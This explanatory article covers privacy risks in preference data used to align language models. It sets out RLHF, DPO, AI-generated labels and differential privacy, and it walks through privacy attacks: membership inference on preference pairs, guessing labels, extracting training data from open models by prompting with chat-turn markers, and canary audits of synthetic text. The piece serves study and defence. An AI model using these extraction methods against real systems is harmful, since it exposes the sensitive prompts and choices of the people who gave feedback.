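# Synthetic and AI-generated preferences as substitutes for sensitive human feedback

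## What are preference comparisons, and how can a machine supply them?

A preference comparison is a record of a choice between two answers to the same question. Developers of language models collect many such records and use them to tune a model towards the answers people like, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These records can reveal sensitive information. Suppose a man tells a health chatbot that he has HIV, that treatment has kept the virus undetectable for two years, and that he has started seeing someone, and asks whether he has to tell them. The chatbot shows him two answers, and he picks Answer A, which explains that people with an undetectable viral load do not pass the virus on through sex, adds that disclosure laws vary by place, and leaves the decision with him. Answer B urges him to tell his partner before they have sex, because his partner has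 a right to choose.

That record has a prompt, two candidate answers and a label, which is the click. The prompt reveals a diagnosis, and the label reveals a view of what partners owe each other. If the labeller had been a doctor paid to rate answers, the click would have revealed a professional judgement on contested advice, and the prompt would have revealed somebody else's illness. A model wrote the answers, but they respond to his question, so anyone who reads them can work out what he asked. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) makes the same point about real datasets, where prompts can disclose health or identity and feedback can disclose private beliefs.

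One remedy is to have a machine supply some or all of the preference record. How much does that protect privacy, and does a model tuned on a machine's choices end up with the same values as one tuned on a person's?

### How a click becomes training

Before training a model on comparisons, developers normally teach it to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce good answers word by word. They then use comparisons partly because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

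A click carries no magnitude, so something has to turn clicks into numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, its reward, and that the chance of someone choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so A should win about 73 choices in 100. A gap of 2 gives 88, and equal scores give 50. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. On questions about values, a single pair of scores can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. The best-fitting gap is zero if half of all users firmly want A and the other half firmly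 want B, and it is also zero if all users are indifferent.

To score answers nobody has rated, developers fit a reward model, which is a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares the survey's title, derives the loss that the fitting minimises, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the man's choice of A gives a loss of 0.31. Had he chosen B, the loss would have been 1.31, and the update would have pushed the scores more strongly in the opposite direction.

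Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. The objective is the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

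The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known best solution: the ideal model gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Turn that equation round and the reward becomes β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the reference probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. For a record in which A won, the loss that remains is

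loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from the frozen reference model. When training begins the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Take β = 0.1, and suppose that training has raised the log-probability of answer A by 5 and lowered that of B by 5. The expression inside σ is now 1, the model implies a 73% chance of choosing A, and the loss has fallen to 0.31. Each update also carries a weight that shrinks as the model gets the pair right, from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 here. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

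So the label decides which answer becomes more probable. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that flipping the label without changing the text changes the DPO update along a single direction in the model's parameter space, and that the text alone determines that direction. The man's click therefore affects the weights, but whether an outsider can recover it from them has to be tested.

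### Three substitutions

Neither loss depends on who made the choice, so a machine can replace a human annotator without any change to the training code. The machine can supply different parts of the record, and the privacy consequences depend on which parts it supplies.

The smallest change is AI labelling, in which real people still write the prompts but a language model prompted to compare answers, called an AI judge, supplies the label. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set-up. The judge receives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the text with its two candidate answers, and finally a line asking it to name the better one. The researchers use the probabilities that the judge will produce "1" or "2" next as a soft label, say 0.6 to 0.4. Because judges can favour an answer for its position, they run every pair twice with the order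 reversed and average the results. They also tried a version without comparisons, in which the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning and the rating serves as the reward. In the HIV example, AI labelling means the man doesn't have to click on an answer, but his question stays in the dataset and another model processes it.

Developers can instead generate the whole record. A model makes up a patient's question about disclosure, writes two answers and picks one. This step uses no private records, although the model was trained on human writing and often on earlier human comparisons.

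Private synthesis deliberately keeps a link to human choices by fitting synthetic comparisons to private ones, under a mathematical limit on how much any single record can influence the result. Gao and Yang built one such system, DPPrefSyn, which sorts private comparisons into groups with similar tastes and fits a small reward model to each group, adding noise in the process. It then has a language model write several answers to each public prompt, draws one of the reward models at random in proportion to the size of its group, and keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the preferred and rejected pair. A person's private choices, combined with those of people with similar tastes, therefore help label answers to other people's public prompts.

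| Approach | Prompt | Candidate answers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Real user or paid writer | Usually a model | Person |
| AI labelling | Real user or paid writer | Usually a model | AI judge |
| Generation from scratch | Model | Model | Model |
| Private synthesis | Public source | Model | Reward models fitted to private human comparisons |

### Why developers turned to AI feedback

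Training on labels or rewards from a model is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The term comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The experiment combined human and machine contributions, and aimed to train a model to decline harmful requests without human labels for harm. In the first stage, the model answered provocative prompts, criticised its answers against a written principle, rewrote them, and then learned from the rewrites by SFT. In the second stage, the tuned model wrote pairs of answers. A separate feedback model received each pair as a multiple-choice question, along with one of 16 principles drawn at random, and its probabilities for the two options became the label.

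That produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, which the team combined with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train one reward model. People wrote 42,496 of the harmlessness prompts, and a model wrote the other 140,335. About three quarters of the harmlessness comparisons were therefore entirely synthetic, while the rest had human-written prompts and AI labels.

Small choices in the labelling affected the finished model. Soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities ran close to 0 or 1, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme answers until the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The principles were also vague. One was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. That doesn't settle whether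 to leave the decision about HIV with the man or urge him to tell his partner, so the choice depends on the feedback model's own leanings.

Bai and colleagues gave four motives: to supervise AI systems with less human labour, to stop models from dodging difficult questions, to make the training goals easy to understand, and to avoid collecting new labels every time the goals changed. Privacy was not among them, and it did not motivate Lee and colleagues either. They presented AI labels as a way to avoid the expense of human ones, and estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper. The gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that a human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI label less than a cent.

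At those prices RLAIF became a default method, and by Lambert's account most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training now contain synthetic preferences. Some developers have also stopped using a judge. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred answers came from a language model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from a sibling with 0.6 billion, so the label records only which model wrote each answer. Since late 2024 developers have also used rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no checkable answer. A rubric is a list of criteria that a model often drafts for each prompt and a judge then applies. Companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while synthetic labels are consistent but biased. The savings from synthetic labels don't justify that bias if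 it concerns values.

Anthropic has gone furthest in having the model build its own training material. In January 2026 it replaced its earlier list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. The listed authors include several Claude models. According to Anthropic's accompanying statement, Claude uses the document to construct synthetic training data, which includes all the parts of a preference comparison: conversations to which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses. The statement gives no figure for how much of Claude's training comes from this source. It presents the practice as a way of shaping character and does not claim that it protects users.

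### What a privacy guarantee promises

Researchers who did set out to protect people brought a definition with them from statistics and computer science. Differential privacy (DP) promises that an analysis will come out much the same with your record in it or without. That is the plain-language version of Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which issued the final text in 2025. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and a procedure M with some randomness in it, such as a training run with added noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

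Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε keeps the two probabilities closer together and usually requires more noise, which reduces accuracy. δ is a small extra allowance that makes some kinds of noise usable. When δ = 0, the limit is strict.

Suppose an adversary knows the man's question and both answers, and thinks it equally likely that he chose A or B. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the training protects his label with budget ε and δ = 0, the adversary can't use the finished model to multiply those odds by more than e^ε, even with unlimited computing power. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.72, so even odds can become at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 73%. An adversary who started at 10% could reach at most 23%. Starting from even odds, the maximum is 88% at ε = 2. At ε = 8 it is 99.97%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection in the worst case.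 A real attack may fall well short of these limits.

DP restricts only what an observer learns from the inclusion of this man's record. If the model shows that most people with undetectable HIV prefer answer A, an observer may guess that he does too, and could have made the same guess if he had never taken part. The noise also doesn't protect the original records, and Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee completely. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023), an early use of DP to protect people who give preference feedback, covers two arrangements. In the central one, the developer holds the true labels and protects what it releases. In the local one, the developer receives only labels that are already randomised, so the man need not trust it with his true choice.

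A property called post-processing makes synthetic data attractive. Once a procedure has produced a private output, nothing computed from that output alone can weaken the guarantee. This is because the inequality covers every set of outputs, including whichever set would lead a later computation to a given result. A company can therefore generate one private synthetic dataset and train ten models on it, by DPO or reinforcement learning, with no further loss of privacy. Going back to the original comparisons does weaken the guarantee, because privacy budgets add up. Two passes at ε = 1 come to ε = 2, which raises the ceiling on the odds from 2.72 to 7.39.

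All of this depends on what counts as one record, which authors define differently. Jiang and colleagues use preference privacy, in which neighbouring datasets differ in a single label and the prompt and both answers are treated as public. That suits a project in which raters compare summaries of public Reddit posts. It would not protect the question from the man with HIV, which is more dangerous to reveal than the label, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for sensitive prompts in general. Gao and Yang use full-record privacy, which covers the prompt, the answers and the label together.

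Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may leave hundreds of comparisons, and a privacy guarantee for each one gives much weaker protection for all of them together. With δ = 0, applying the inequality once for each of ten labels at ε = 1 gives a factor of e^10, about 22,000. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) therefore defines neighbouring datasets as ones that differ in all the labels of one user, with single-label protection as the special case of a user who gave only one. That definition still treats prompts and answers as public, so the guarantee can cover all of a person's labels without protecting a diagnosis mentioned in a prompt. Two systems with ε = 1 may offer quite different protection, so the number means little unless the developer says whether it applies to a click, a conversation or a person.

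## What can a trained model reveal about the people who gave feedback?

Anyone who opens the company's files can read the man's question about HIV and see which answer he clicked. This information is harder to get from a model trained on that record. Training on the record slightly changed the model's billions of parameters, and an outsider has to infer what the record contained from how the model behaves. What the outsider could learn depends on which part of the comparison they can recover.

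### What there is to lose

The prompt usually contains the most personal information. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who describes a diagnosis of early-onset Parkinson's disease two years ago, hand tremors and poor sleep, and asks about changing drugs. The message contains no name, but a colleague could probably work out who wrote it, and a manager who did so might quietly pass the engineer over for promotion. A long chat history reveals more. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model had to infer the age bracket, gender and country of each of 1,057 users from their sanitised histories. For a group of 212 Indian users, it also had to infer religion, income and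 voting preference.

The chosen answer can reveal the same details as the prompt. Developers commonly run SFT on the preferred answers alone before DPO, and Jiang and colleagues point out that this step already leaks the preference. If a model later reproduced the answer that the man with HIV chose, a former partner who recognised his situation could learn which advice he had approved and use that against him in a dispute.

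A preference label is a single bit that can be interpreted only by someone who has both of the texts being compared. A label on a political or ethical question can expose the rater's stance, which Jiang and colleagues say could lead to harassment or employment discrimination. *PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on professionals. A patient's lawyer might later quote a doctor's choice between two suggested diagnoses. A policymaker who rates analyses of a proposal may reveal a position before announcing it.

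Hundreds of labels from one person may together reveal a profile that no single label would. An annotation company could use such a profile to drop raters whose politics a client disliked.

### Testing whether a comparison was in the training data

The best-developed attack on preference data is a form of membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training set. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, call their version PREMIA. The attacker begins with a complete candidate record: a prompt x, two answers, and a note of which one won. The attacker then looks up the probability that the tuned model gives to each answer y, and divides it by the probability from a reference model, usually the SFT model:

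ρ(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

The division matters because any competent model gives a fairly high probability to a commonplace answer. The ratio shows how much preference tuning changed that probability. A high ratio for the winner, or a low one for the loser, suggests that the developer trained on that very text. To test the whole comparison, PREMIA takes the difference:

Δρ = ρ(chosen) − ρ(rejected)

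In the earlier DPO example, training raised the log-probability of answer A by 5 and lowered that of B by 5. The ratios are e^5, about 148, and e^−5, about 0.007, so their difference, Δρ, is about 148. If the developer had left a similar comparison out of training, the model would still have learned the general preference, so the log-probabilities might move by +2 and −1, giving a Δρ of about 7.4 − 0.4 = 7. The attacker sets a threshold for Δρ and classifies every record above it as a member of the training set.

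Feng and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen training record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. They tuned models of up to seven billion parameters on two public datasets. One consists of questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the answer with more votes counts as preferred. The other comes from the film site IMDB, and the text with the more positive sentiment counts as preferred. They tuned each model once with DPO and once with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF with a separate reward model.

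| Dataset | Model | AUROC after DPO | AUROC after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | GPT-2 (smallest version) | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Stack Exchange | Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| IMDB | GPT-2 (smallest version) | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| IMDB | Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The attack works much better when it compares the chosen and rejected answers than when it uses either one alone. For Mistral-7B on Stack Exchange, it scored 0.93 with the pair, 0.80 with the chosen answer alone and 0.76 with the rejected one alone. It scored only 0.55 on a model that had SFT but no preference tuning.

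The IMDB result is close to chance for Mistral because the task is easy. After seeing a fifth of the data once, the model could identify the preferred text in a pair more than 90% of the time, so it could fit the rest without memorising individual pairs. GPT-2 is weaker and memorised more. Comparisons about contested values are probably more like Stack Exchange than IMDB, since no simple rule like "choose the cheerful one" predicts what people will choose.

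### Why DPO exposes more than PPO

Every DPO update changes the probability of the exact words in the recorded answers. With PPO, those answers affect the language model only through the reward model's scores.

Feng and colleagues support this with a theoretical argument that DPO fits its training comparisons more closely than PPO and generalises less well. They compare upper limits on the two methods' errors and leave out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the argument explains how DPO could overfit but doesn't prove that it must. Their measurements are more persuasive. PPO also did better on the task: Mistral-7B's average reward on Stack Exchange rose from −1.95 after SFT to −0.77 after PPO and −1.04 after DPO.

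This result doesn't show that PPO is safe, because Feng and colleagues attacked only the finished language model and not the reward model, which learns directly from people's choices. A developer who publishes the reward model may reveal more about those people than one would expect from the 0.52.

### How far to trust the 0.93

Feng and colleagues describe PREMIA as optimistic. It needs the probabilities of particular answers and a suitable reference model, which an attacker can get for an open model but usually not for a closed one. The reference model doesn't have to be an exact match. When they used the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA as the reference for the 7-billion-parameter version, the attack still reached 0.88 on Stack Exchange.

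The models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the training was aggressive. Feng and colleagues' DPO runs made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, while Jiang and colleagues made one pass at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Feng and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which tolerates larger steps, but repeated passes do encourage memorisation.

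A model given lighter training also leaked information about its training data. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for only 100 DPO steps on a pool of 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their adapted attack reached an average AUROC of 0.80. They took members and non-members from the same pool, so the attack was probably not just telling two datasets apart. But each run tested at most 100 members, and a small training set makes memorisation easier. Gao and Yang's PREMIA-style attack on models trained on their private synthetic comparisons did little better than guessing.

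A membership inference attack with an AUROC of 0.93 would often be less dangerous in practice than that score suggests. Such an attack could correctly flag 85% of the records that were in the training data and wrongly flag 15% of those that were not. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 candidate records, of which 100 were in the training data. The attack flags 85 of those 100 and 1,485 others, so only about 5% of the flagged records were in the training data. The attack is much more useful to someone who already has good reason to suspect that a particular record was included.

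An attacker using PREMIA must already have a person's question, both answers and the person's choice, and learns only that the developer probably trained on them. The attack therefore detects membership in the training data but doesn't reveal an unknown opinion. Membership alone can sometimes be harmful. If every comparison in a dataset came from patients at an HIV clinic, membership would confirm a diagnosis. It reveals almost nothing when the data are Stack Exchange votes, which anyone can look up.

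### Guessing the label

PREMIA could be adapted to infer people's opinions. Swapping the two answers changes the sign of Δρ but not its size, so an attacker who knows the texts but not the label can use the sign to guess which answer the person preferred.

Jiang and colleagues tried essentially this attack. They compared how much tuning had raised each answer's log-probability over the original pretrained model's, and guessed that the answer with the larger rise was the preferred one. Because a correct guess may reflect only general taste rather than a leak, they measured how much preference tuning improved the guesses on training pairs and subtracted the improvement on held-out pairs. If tuning raises accuracy from 50% to 75% on training pairs and from 50% to 65% on held-out pairs, the extra 10 points on training pairs look like memorisation.

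After ordinary DPO, the attacker's actual advantage was 9.8 points on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 7.4 on summaries of Reddit posts and 9.6 on UltraFeedback. An AI model supplied the UltraFeedback labels, so only the other two results concern human choices. After a single training pass, memorisation gave the attacker roughly 7 to 10 extra correct guesses per 100 training labels. Adding noise during training reduced the advantage to about one point or less.

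This is the closest published work comes to recovering an individual's opinion from a tuned model, and the leak is modest. Jiang and colleagues present their attack as a simple check, so a more determined attacker may do better. The average may also hide differences in risk between people. An attacker who guesses from general taste will be right about conventional choices and wrong about unusual ones. Such guesses therefore don't expose a person with a minority view, but the model's memorisation of their choices would.

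### Getting the text back out

All these attacks assume that the attacker already has the text. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used only the model. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins, and developers normally introduce those markers only in the later stages of training. When the researchers gave an open model the marker that opens a user's turn, it generated a user's question and then an answer. Many of the results were very close to real training examples.

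To measure how close each output was to the SFT data, they used an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. They compared each output with every SFT example and counted it as memorised if any similarity was 0.95 or more, a threshold they chose by inspecting samples. In one case the model reproduced a multiple-choice maths question with different wrong options. The embedding similarity was 0.99, but a character-by-character comparison gave 0.70 and would have missed it. They conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data at least tenfold.

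Their main test used a million outputs from OLMo 2 13B, an open model whose developers published the training data. The model reproduced some training examples far more readily than others, especially those with near-duplicates in the data. To test how useful the extracted data was, the researchers trained the smaller OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples. It scored 60.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 61.2% when trained on the original data. On following instructions, it scored only 50%, compared with 66%. These scores show that the extracted data was useful, but not how many examples were copies, since a model can also learn from new text in the same style.

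None of the recovered data was human preference feedback. OLMo 2's training included 378,000 comparisons for DPO, but Barbero and colleagues searched for matches in the SFT data. Their second experiment recovered maths questions from a model trained by reinforcement learning. An extracted conversation contains one answer and no label, so it can't show what anyone rejected. It could still expose a sensitive prompt, but the researchers recognised copies only because they had the original data. Without it, an outsider would have trouble telling a real patient's question from an invented one.

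The model in the maths experiment was trained with PPO, and it still repeated some training questions word for word. For some questions, the model's probability of producing them rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during reinforcement learning. PREMIA would miss this because it takes the prompt as given and measures only the answers. PPO may therefore hide which answer a person preferred but still expose what they asked.

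### Inferring who the labeller is

Nobody appears to have published an attack that recovers a labeller's politics, religion or health from a reward model or a tuned chatbot. Concern about such attacks rests on research into other kinds of data. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that language models can reliably identify people's politics from forum posts, even when the posts aren't explicitly political, and that accuracy improves substantially when the model combines its guesses across many posts by one user. Combining many labels from one person might improve guesses in the same way, but a click contains much less information than a post.

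Research on annotators suggests that labelling habits are personal. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained models to predict how individual people would label texts. Giving the model an annotator's ID helped far more than giving it their age, gender, race and education. Those details helped mainly when the combination was unique to one annotator and so worked as an ID. If habits are that distinctive, someone with two sets of anonymous labels might be able to tell that the same person produced both. But if demographic groups don't label in consistently different ways, it will be hard to infer a person's race or age from their labels. Beliefs may be easier to infer, at least when the questions are about values. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which trains models to imitate particular annotators, warns that repeated behaviour may reflect demographic, cultural or ideological patterns,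 and that nobody should use such models to infer private attributes.

All of these methods need data already grouped by person. An ordinary reward model combines many people's choices and contains no record of who made which, so an attacker would first have to separate them. A reward model fitted to one user's choices, or a leak of the original logs, would remove that obstacle.

A model trained on pooled feedback can still reveal facts about the group that gave it. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) deals with attacks that use a model's behaviour to estimate statistics about its training data, such as the share of records with some attribute. If a hospital tuned a model on its doctors' choices, a competitor or an insurer might work out that the doctors tend to advise against a particular operation, without identifying any individual doctor's choice. Differential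 privacy for single records doesn't hide such general patterns.

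## Does using an AI labeller remove the privacy risk?

If an AI judge labels the comparison about HIV, the man never has to choose between the two answers, so a model trained on the record can't reveal his choice. Suppose a developer trains on his question, the two answers and the judge's label, and nothing in the process depends on which answer he would have preferred. Every possible trained model is then just as likely if he favours A as if he favours B. This satisfies the differential privacy definition of preference privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0, without added noise. The label-guessing attack from Jiang and colleagues would recover only the judge's choice.

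The argument fails if the developer records or uses the user's opinion in some other way. If the app still shows him two answers and logs his click, that log can leak, whatever labels the developer trains on. A developer might also try several AI judges and keep the one that agrees best with users' clicks, which gives the clicks a small influence on the model. The guarantee covers only the label. Whether the rest of the record can leak private information depends on which parts of it a machine supplies.

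| Substitution | Who sees the real prompt | Whose labels influence the result | What the final model could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labelling | The developer, and the judge's provider if that is another company | The judge, and the people whose feedback trained it | Users' prompts, and details that the answers repeat |
| Generation from scratch | Nobody, because no user wrote one | The generator and judge, and the people whose feedback trained them | Text that the generator memorised in its own training |
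| Private synthesis | The developer, who holds the private records | The people in the private data, within the privacy budget | Patterns in the group, and a limited amount about any one record |

### Real prompts stay in the data

AI labelling leaves the man's question, with his diagnosis, in the training data. Real questions contain a lot of such material. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined about 12,000 instructions from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. The dataset's publishers had already tried to remove every conversation containing personally identifying information. The researchers used a language model to flag sensitive passages, had people verify the results, and still found at least a thousand such passages. One user had pasted in a medical report and asked for the date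 of service and the provider's name.

Better filters would only partly help. Yu and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 missed some personal information in more than a fifth of the documents, although it did far better than earlier tools. A message can also identify its writer without containing anything a filter would look for, as the question from the Bay Area engineer with Parkinson's disease did.

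AI labelling does remove one group of readers, the paid annotators who read users' questions in ordinary RLHF so they can rate the answers. Removing names by hand doesn't prevent this exposure, because somebody has to read the text to find the names. If the AI judge runs on the developer's own computers, no annotator needs to see the man's question. That may be the larger benefit for him, since a stranger reading his message exposes him more immediately than the faint trace of one click in the model's parameters.

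### An outside provider may receive the prompts

A developer that uses another company's model as its judge has to send that company the prompt and both answers. If a user mentions his diagnosis in the prompt, both companies then have it. Adding noise during training doesn't prevent this, because the second company receives the prompt before training begins.

Outside models are so convenient that even privacy researchers use them. To compare real instructions with synthetic ones, Yu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answer both sets. The real instructions were already public, so this exposed no private information. But a company that did the same with its users' private messages would disclose them all to OpenAI. The simplest way to avoid this is to run an open model in-house.

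### Earlier people's feedback

The guarantee of ε = 0 applies to the man but not to the people whose choices trained the judge. The judge is typically a chat model trained with RLHF, so those people's choices affect which answers it prefers and, through its labels, the new model. Barbero and colleagues make a similar point about distillation, which is training one model on another's output. Since models repeat some of their training data, a developer who distils from a model is partly training on that model's original data.

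A privacy guarantee can easily miss the people whose preferences trained the AI labeller. In Yu and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, the synthetic instructions came with a formal privacy budget that protected the people who wrote the originals. But the scores came from an off-the-shelf reward model that someone else had trained on human preferences, and the budget didn't cover the people who gave those preferences. The preferences were public in this case, but when the labeller is a commercial model, outsiders usually can't tell whose feedback went into it or on what terms.

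An attacker could probably learn very little about one of those earlier raters from labels alone, because the judge's training pools many people's choices and each label it produces conveys at most one bit. No published attack appears to have recovered an individual's choice from a second model trained on a judge's labels. But the difficulty of such an attack is a guess, and the leak has a proven mathematical limit only if the judge's own training was differentially private.

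### Synthetic text can repeat real text

A generator produces whole sentences, which can convey far more than labels. Barbero and colleagues extracted training data from open models using an attack based on a recipe for making synthetic data. A developer who follows that recipe to avoid using real people's questions may therefore still collect some from an earlier dataset.

The risk is greater when a developer tunes the generator on private text so that its output resembles that text. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured what leaks to someone who sees only the synthetic output. They tuned Mistral-7B, without differential privacy, on 43,296 excerpts from film reviews and separately on 120,000 news articles, and had each tuned model write as many synthetic texts as there were real ones. Before tuning, they created canaries, which are artificial records planted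 for testing, and gave each a 50% chance of being included in the training data. The attacker had to work out which canaries had been included.

In one version of the attack, the attacker counts short runs of words in the synthetic text. Suppose "undetectable viral" occurs 40 times and "load" comes next in 30 of them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and one added to every count to avoid zeros, the estimated probability of "load" is (30 + 1) / (40 + 10,000), or about 0.0031. If "load" had come next only 3 times, the estimate would be about 0.0004. The attacker multiplies these estimates across all the words of a canary, then divides by the average result from comparable reference models. A high ratio suggests that the canary was in the training data. In another version, the attacker finds the synthetic texts most similar to the canary and averages their similarity scores.

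The attacks reached an AUROC of 0.71 on the film reviews and 0.66 on the news. Meeus and colleagues planted each canary more than once to strengthen the signal, so a message that a person sent once would probably be harder to detect. But an audit gives only a lower bound on the leak, and a better attack might find more.

Keeping the model private and releasing only its synthetic text reduces the risk. For a canary to be as exposed through the text as through the model, it had to occur eight times as often in the training data. A model memorises unusual text more strongly, which helps an attacker who can query the model, but it seldom reproduces such text when asked for ordinary reviews. The canaries most exposed through synthetic text began conventionally and then turned strange. The ordinary opening made the model likely to generate a similar one, and the model had memorised the odd ending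 that followed. Personal questions often follow this pattern. The man's message might begin like thousands of others about HIV and dating and then mention something true only of him.

Meeus and colleagues tested reviews and news articles, not preference comparisons, so their numbers don't transfer directly. But they show that synthetic text can contain evidence about the real text its generator learned from. To set an upper limit on that evidence, a developer has to limit what the generator learns from each person.

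### Replacing the prompts with private synthetic ones

Yu and colleagues did this for prompts. They took about 180,000 real instructions from 2023 chatbot conversations and tuned LLaMA, an open model from Meta, to write similar ones. LLaMA's original training data predated the conversations, so it couldn't already contain them. During tuning, the training algorithm capped the influence of each instruction on each update and added random noise to the total, which gives the generator a differential privacy guarantee. By the post-processing property, the researchers could then generate any number of synthetic instructions without further loss of privacy, and they generated a million. In a separate test, generators tuned without this protection memorised and repeated training examples, but the protected ones did not.

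Noise also made the synthetic instructions less like the real ones, with too many of some kinds and too few of others. The researchers corrected the mix with a filter:

1. An embedding model places the million synthetic instructions on a map of meanings, and an algorithm sorts them into 1,000 clusters. One cluster contained coding questions about Python.
2. Each real instruction casts one vote for the nearest cluster.
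3. The researchers add random noise to each cluster's total, with a standard deviation of 10.
4. They keep synthetic instructions from each cluster in proportion to its noisy total.

If a cluster gets 540 votes from real instructions and the noise happens to be −8, the filter keeps 532 synthetic instructions from that cluster. The average cluster gets 180 votes, so noise of about 10 has little effect. With many more clusters, each would get fewer votes and the noise would matter more. Filtering added almost no privacy loss (the overall ε rose from 5.94 to 5.98), because one person's instruction can change one total by one vote and the researchers use the totals only once. It also raised the similarity between synthetic and real instructions from 0.912 to 0.975, on a scale where 1 means the two collections of text are indistinguishable.

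To test whether the result was useful, they tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of 180,000 instructions, with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4 then judged the tuned models against a baseline trained on FLAN, a public collection of instructions for standard language tasks.

| Instructions used for tuning | Privacy budget (ε) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public FLAN instructions (the baseline) | Not needed | 50% |
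| Real, with no protection | None | 68.9% |
| Real, with noise added while tuning the final model | 5.94 | 60.7% |
| Synthetic, unfiltered | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Synthetic, filtered | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, filtered | 2.91 | 65.6% |

Models trained on the filtered synthetic instructions did about one percentage point worse than those trained on the real ones, and much better than models that were protected directly. Yu and colleagues suggest that direct protection does worse because a developer who trains on real instructions must protect the answers too, and answers are usually much longer. Synthetic instructions are already private, so the developer can train on them in the ordinary way. In the reinforcement learning experiment, a smaller model improved along nearly the same curve with synthetic instructions as with real ones.

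This method reverses the usual substitution: a machine supplies the prompts, and people can still supply the labels. That may be the better option for a developer worried about values, because it hides the diagnosis but keeps human judgement about what to do. It doesn't protect the choices of the people who label the synthetic prompts, but they no longer read anyone's real messages.

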